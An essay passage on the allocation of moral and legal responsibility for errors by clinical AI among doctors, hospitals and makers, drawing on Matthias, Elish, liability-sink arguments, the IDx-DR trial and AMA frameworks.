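The trainee in the emergency department seems to have control, since she can order the scan or send the man home whatever the program lists. Whether she has enough knowledge is less clear. She can be responsible for following advice she didn't know was wrong, because ignorance excuses her only if she could not reasonably have found out. She has a poor excuse if the program cites an operation the man never had and she does not ask him about it, but a good one if an overnight update made the program less accurate and nobody told her.

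Time pressure weakens both the doctor's control and her knowledge. Suppose she needs five minutes to check a suggestion properly, and the program makes 60 suggestions during a ten-hour shift. Checking them all would take five hours. She could check any one of them, but she could not check all 60 and still treat her patients, and she does not know in advance which are wrong. The hospital decides how many doctors are on duty, so it has more control than she does over whether anyone checks the advice.

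According to a brief from the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), a US government agency, hospitals often introduce AI to reduce doctors' workload, and doctors may have to review its output less carefully to get that benefit. In interviews for *Physicians’ Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (2025), one physician predicted, "I simply wouldn’t check it anymore". Another thought an assistant and a senior physician would still catch errors because both reviewed the findings. But a second reviewer helps only if he looks at the case himself, unlike the senior physician who countersigned the trainee's note without seeing her patient.

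These were predictions, but the experiments on wrong advice also found that doctors missed many errors, even when they had no other patients waiting. A reviewing doctor therefore meets the two conditions to a degree that depends on how much time she has and whether she can compare the advice with something she can see herself.

### What the doctor brings to the decision

The physicians Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard defended the doctor's responsibility in an October 2026 commentary in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*. According to *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (UVA Research News, 2026), they accept that AI can already match or exceed doctors at some tasks, including diagnosis from written cases and electronic records. But they argue that choosing a patient's care is different because it has no single correct answer.

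Suppose the man with chest pain has a clot, but he nearly died of a bleeding ulcer last year and fears another bleed more than the clot. Even if the program identified the disease correctly, the usual blood-thinning treatment may be wrong for him. Parsons and Rodman note that trials and guidelines reflect the patients researchers have studied, while many real patients have several illnesses or different goals. A doctor often has good reason to depart from the textbook answer, and Parsons and Rodman write that "someone must answer for that deviation".

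Parsons and Rodman also argue that a doctor accountable for the result weighs the options differently from "a system with nothing to lose". She may expect to see the patient again, so she considers which choice would preserve his trust if things went badly. They add that she truly owns the decision only if she still reasons about it and has a stake in the outcome. A doctor who approves 60 suggestions without checking them fails this test, so their argument does not justify holding her responsible merely because her name is on the record.

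Patients may also want one person to answer for their care. In focus groups for *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (2026), patients consistently wanted a physician to remain responsible for medical decisions. "There has to be a physician behind it," one said. Patients can ask a doctor for an explanation much more easily than they can question a software company. The physicians in the study agreed that they were responsible, but objected that they did not control how the systems worked.

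A personal stake can also make a doctor's decisions worse. A doctor who fears a complaint may order a scan that protects her more than it helps the patient. A hurried doctor may also not ask what the patient wants. *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) describes a possible system that would talk to patients directly, for instance about their worries over starting insulin. If such systems work, doctors will no longer be the only ones who can take a patient's wishes into account. Parsons and Rodman could still reply that the system would lose nothing if the treatment failed.

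The JAMA article by Emanuel and colleagues more directly challenges the case for leaving final responsibility with the doctor. It predicted that AI alone would soon outperform doctors who use it. According to Medical Economics, it also claimed that physicians who oversee AI might make care worse for patients. TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress* reports that the JAMA article's authors include Neal Khosla, chief executive of Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla, founder of the investment firm Khosla Ventures. Both could profit if hospitals relied less on doctors, though that does not make the forecast wrong.

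The forecast is about mental tasks such as diagnosis, while Parsons and Rodman focus mainly on what to do next. Both could be right, and their commentary gives little reason for a doctor to overrule a more accurate program about which disease a patient has. In practice, diagnosing and deciding what to do next overlap. Whether the man needs a scan depends partly on how much risk of a missed clot he is willing to accept, so someone has to discuss that risk with him before the diagnosis is final.

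### When nobody controls the machine

Matthias writes that an operator who follows an ordinary machine's manual can predict what the machine will do and accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine does not behave as the manual describes, the maker is responsible. Matthias argues that learning programs do not fit this arrangement because nobody writes their behaviour line by line, and some keep changing after the sale. If neither the maker nor the operator can predict what such a program will do, it would be unjust to blame either of them. He calls this the responsibility gap.

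One of Matthias's examples is a program that looks for lung cancer cells in biopsy images, for use in rural areas without a senior pathologist. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms, which can cause a healthy person distress and expense. In his view, the programmer is not to blame for a false alarm if everyone knew the program's limits beforehand. He rejects having an expert verify each diagnosis, because a clinic with an expert would not need the program.

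That reply works for a remote clinic but not for most hospitals, which use such programs alongside doctors who can examine the patient. Many makers also fix a medical program's behaviour before release and change it only through updates, so they can test each version. They cannot predict every output, but they can measure how often the program is wrong. Matthias objects that a statistic does not rule out any particular error, but medicine often assigns responsibility based on statistics. A drug company cannot predict which patients will have a side effect, yet regulators expect it to find out how common it is and warn doctors. The cancer program's designers also chose to accept more false alarms, and they can be asked to defend that choice.

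Some errors will remain for which nobody deserves blame, but a patient harmed by one still needs money for his care. Matthias himself notes that societies already use taxes and insurance to share the cost of accidents that were no one's fault, and they could compensate these patients in the same way.

### The person nearest the accident

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) is concerned that people will blame the wrong person when an automated system fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Similarly, a person who works with an automated system can become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for its failure despite having had little control over it, which protects the machine's reputation.

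Her main example is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Workers clearing a clogged pipe accidentally cut off part of the cooling system. The reactor shut itself down, but a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators relied on a reading from another tank. They wrongly concluded that there was too much water and turned off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

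Newspapers blamed human error. Managers had ignored earlier trouble with the plant's filters, and workers had been told to test valves in a way that saved money. A presidential commission found faults throughout the system but wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident without the human failures.

Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the accident worse, so her argument does not excuse every doctor who follows a bad recommendation. Limited control reduces a person's responsibility without removing it. Her argument does affect how a hospital should investigate. If the trainee missed a clot, the hospital should find out what the program displayed, who chose that display, and whether anyone had reported similar failures. The clinician named on Nolla's acne prescriptions in Utah is in a weaker position than the trainee, because patients will complain first to that clinician,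 who did not choose the treatment.

Lawton and colleagues apply the same idea to the law. They call the clinician a "liability sink", by analogy with a heat sink, which draws unwanted heat away from a machine. Under guidance from England's National Health Service, a health professional must make the final decision and may be legally accountable for it. In one of their examples, a program recommends insulin, and the clinician does not know that the program is less accurate for some ethnic groups. They compare her to a driver whose car hands back control just before a crash. In many collisions involving Tesla's Autopilot, the software stopped controlling the car less than a second before impact.

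Lawton and colleagues expect patients to sue the clinician, since her negligence is easier to prove than a defect in the program. Her employer may pay the damages, but this does not protect her reputation, because the court has still found her at fault. They add that clinicians involved in a patient's injury can suffer depression or post-traumatic stress. Learning from the mistake can help them cope, but they can learn little from an error that nobody can explain.

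Lawton and colleagues expect many clinicians to respond by turning the program off. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, gives this some support. It describes studies in which clinicians' trust fell sharply after they saw an AI error, even though the system was performing as well as expected.

The liability sink is still largely a prediction, because courts have decided few cases about clinical AI. Removing all liability from clinicians would remove one reason to catch the errors they can see. Lawton and colleagues instead propose changing what the program displays. In the diabetes example, it could predict the effect of each treatment on the patient's blood tests and risk of a heart attack, leaving him and his clinician to choose. They concede that this might not remove the clinician's liability, but think she would accept liability more readily for a decision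 she understood.

This design would give the clinician a clearer role, but it might not make her decisions more accurate. The radiologists in Agarwal's study saw probabilities instead of recommendations, and on average they did no better than without the probabilities.

### Must the doctor know when to trust the machine?

Shefali Patil, Christopher Myers and Yemeng Lu-Myers argued in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025 that hospitals place an "almost superhuman" burden on physicians. Doctors are supposed to use AI to avoid errors, but they must also decide each time whether the AI is wrong (Johns Hopkins Medicine, *Rx*, 2025). The researchers cite evidence that people consistently consider physicians more liable than hospitals, vendors or regulators for bad outcomes involving AI.

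Doctors already work with fallible blood tests and fallible colleagues, and the law requires reasonable care, not perfect judgement. This is a fair argument for leaving responsibility with them if they have comparable information about the program. A laboratory can tell a doctor how often a test is wrong and what commonly interferes with it. Myers says physicians complain that AI is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and that they don't know "when or why".

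Doctors cannot make up for this missing information by thinking harder. In *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* (2024), physicians read patients' histories along with an AI system's lists of possible diagnoses. Those who also had to judge how far they could trust the AI were no more accurate than the others, and they overestimated the AI's accuracy by about 30%. The researchers did not warn them when they were too trusting, so the study tested reflection without feedback.

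Patil and colleagues want hospitals to give doctors checklists, practice on simulated patients, and data on when the AI has helped or harmed. The data are probably the most useful, because doctors lack this information. Training has weaker support, given the results of the Pakistani trial.

Many hospitals would struggle to collect such data. Glenn Cohen, a law professor at Harvard, says in the Harvard Gazette's *AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it?* (2026) that federal regulators never review the vast majority of medical AI. Hospitals check it in different ways, and some cannot afford to check it. If all doctors have the same duty to judge the machine's advice, those at poorer hospitals must do so with less information. Makers could reduce this inequality by paying for tests at several kinds of hospital before selling a program.

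### Systems that act without prior review

Hospitals can also avoid relying on a weak review by giving a program a task it can do alone. In 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, the first autonomous diagnostic system in any field of medicine. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that is a leading cause of blindness. Its maker, Digital Diagnostics, now sells it as LumineticsCore and says no physician has to interpret the image or the result.

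*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) enrolled 900 primary care patients who had diabetes but no history of diabetic retinopathy. Clinic staff photographed the patients' eyes, and an AI program checked the photographs for more-than-mild retinopathy. The researchers compared its results with those of a specialist reading centre in Wisconsin, which used more detailed images.

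The program could analyse the images of 96.1% of patients. Abràmoff and colleagues report that it had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, exceeding their targets of 85% and 82.5%. But the confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true sensitivity could be below the target. Michael Abràmoff, who led the trial, had founded the company.

A positive result comes with an instruction to refer the patient to an eye specialist, and a negative one with a recommendation to test again in 12 months. Suppose a clinic tests 1,000 people, of whom 100 have more than mild retinopathy. At the trial's rates, 87 of those 100 would be referred, along with 84 people who do not have it. The specialist would examine all 171 before treating anyone and would catch the false alarms. But the other 13 people with the disease would go home with a negative result that no specialist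 had checked.

This risk may be acceptable because retinopathy usually develops slowly, and because many people with diabetes would otherwise have no eye examination that year. Few family doctors can read retinal photographs well, so requiring them to approve each result would make them responsible for judgments they lack the knowledge to make. They still have to arrange the referral, and they should not rely on a negative result if a patient suddenly loses part of their vision.

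The company accepts liability for the program's diagnostic errors when clinics use it as intended, and carries malpractice insurance. This gives it a financial reason to find faults that no single clinic would notice. Accepting this liability does not make the company responsible when a clinic uses the program on unsuitable patients or forgets to refer a patient.

UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in 2025, gives adults with type 2 diabetes instructions on their insulin dose. Hindustan Times reports that clinicians set the targets and limits in advance, and that the program can withhold advice or tell the patient to seek help. Too much insulin can cause dangerously low blood sugar within hours, so a wrong dose could do harm before a clinician reviews it. The clinician exercises her authority by setting the limits, so she should answer for a maximum dose that she sets too high. She has much less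 control over a dose that the program miscalculates within sensible limits.

In October 2026, Utah's pilot with Doctronic still required a licensed practitioner to authorize every prescription renewal the program handled, so the pilot has not shown how safe the program would be without one. Renewing a prescription carries risks, even if it seems simpler than making a diagnosis because a doctor has already chosen the drug. For example, the patient's kidneys may have weakened since then, making the old dose harmful. While practitioners still review every renewal, Utah could record how often they reject the program's decisions and who turns out to be right. If they approve nearly everything, the state would need to find out whether the program is accurate or the practitioners have stopped checking.

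### Authority that a program has to earn

On October 13, 2026, the AMA published a framework for agentic AI, meaning software that can carry out a series of steps towards a goal with little human direction. According to a summary that Kallur co-wrote for the National Law Review, its central principle is that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence" and kept only while the system performs well. It asks health care providers to answer four questions:

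- What clinical function does the AI perform, for which patients and in what setting?
- What evidence shows that it can do this, and what happens if it fails?
- What may it do, and how much oversight does it need?
- Who is responsible for its risks and results?

IDx-DR performs one task for a defined group of patients. A trial has measured its errors, and its maker has accepted responsibility for them. A language model that can discuss any symptom is not limited to one task or group of patients, so good results on chest pain would not justify letting it make the final diagnosis for skin cancer.

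The framework assigns accountability according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. These criteria are close to Matthias's conditions, but the framework applies them to several parties at once. The trainee might answer for failing to ask about the operation, the hospital for installing the program without testing it, and the maker for hiding a known weakness. Muoio (2026) reports in *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* that the AMA's October 29 framework on who should answer when clinical AI fails builds on this one.

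In August the American Medical Association had published another framework, with the Digital Medicine Society, which appears to give doctors a more permanent claim to final responsibility. It says physicians "remain responsible" for balancing risks and making decisions that reflect each patient's circumstances and goals. Yet it also says the aim is not to preserve every task physicians now perform, as TechTarget reports. The two frameworks are compatible if a program can earn the authority to identify a disease while a doctor helps the patient decide what to do about it.

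The October framework is not binding, and it leaves providers to decide how much evidence is enough. It also commits the AMA to the principle that accountability follows control. Under that principle, a profession that insists on making the final decision must accept more of the blame when it decides badly. This limits how far legislators should go in granting the AMA's request to protect doctors who reject AI advice.

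### Doctor, maker or both?

Suppose a fault in a diagnostic program injures ten patients a year across 50 hospitals. Each injury costs $100,000, and the maker could correct the fault for $300,000. If doctors and their hospitals pay for the injuries, the maker saves nothing by correcting it. The average hospital has one of these injuries every five years and may never recognize the pattern. If the maker has to pay the $1 million a year for the injuries, it has good reason to look for the fault and correct it.

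| | Doctor alone | Shared according to control | Maker alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentives | Maker has little reason to correct faults | Each party has reason to correct what it controls | Hospital has little reason to install and test the program well |
| Compensation | One obvious person to sue, but the patient must prove negligence | Slow if the patient must prove each party's share | Simple if the maker accepts claims, hard if the patient must prove a defect |
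| Catching errors | Doctor has reason to check, but may lack time or information | Maker and hospital look for patterns, doctor checks the patient | Doctor has less reason to check |

Even when IDx-DR performs as its trial predicted, it misses about 13 of every 100 patients with the disease. Those patients may receive nothing if the maker is liable only for defects, but a maker that must compensate all of them may raise the price beyond what the clinics that most need the program can afford. Insurance or a compensation fund could pay for some injuries that occur without fault, but makers would still need a reason to improve their programs, such as higher charges for those with worse records.

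A shared arrangement is the most promising of the three, since the maker can test for faults across many hospitals and the doctor can notice a false entry in one patient's record. A legislature could spare the patient three lawsuits by letting him recover his full loss from any party that was partly liable, and that party could then recover the others' shares from them. The doctor would still have to explain her decision to the patient and, if necessary, to her licensing board.

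A proposal published in Becker's Hospital Review in January 2026 would make developers accountable for design and for disclosing known limitations, hospitals for local testing and training, and clinicians for using the tools appropriately and checking their output in proportion to the risk. It would also require a human to make every final decision about diagnosis and treatment. Applied strictly, this rule would oblige a family doctor to approve a program's diagnosis from eye photographs that she cannot read herself. A better rule would require a doctor's judgement when she can examine the patient, has time to do so, and knows something that could change the decision. The program's maker should be responsible for the result when the task is narrow and the program has performed it well without a doctor.

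Any division of responsibility depends on records. Becker proposes logging which version of a program ran, what it displayed, how uncertain it was, and the clinician's reason for overriding it. Without these logs, a court or medical board may be unable to tell whether the clinician ignored a clear warning or never received one.
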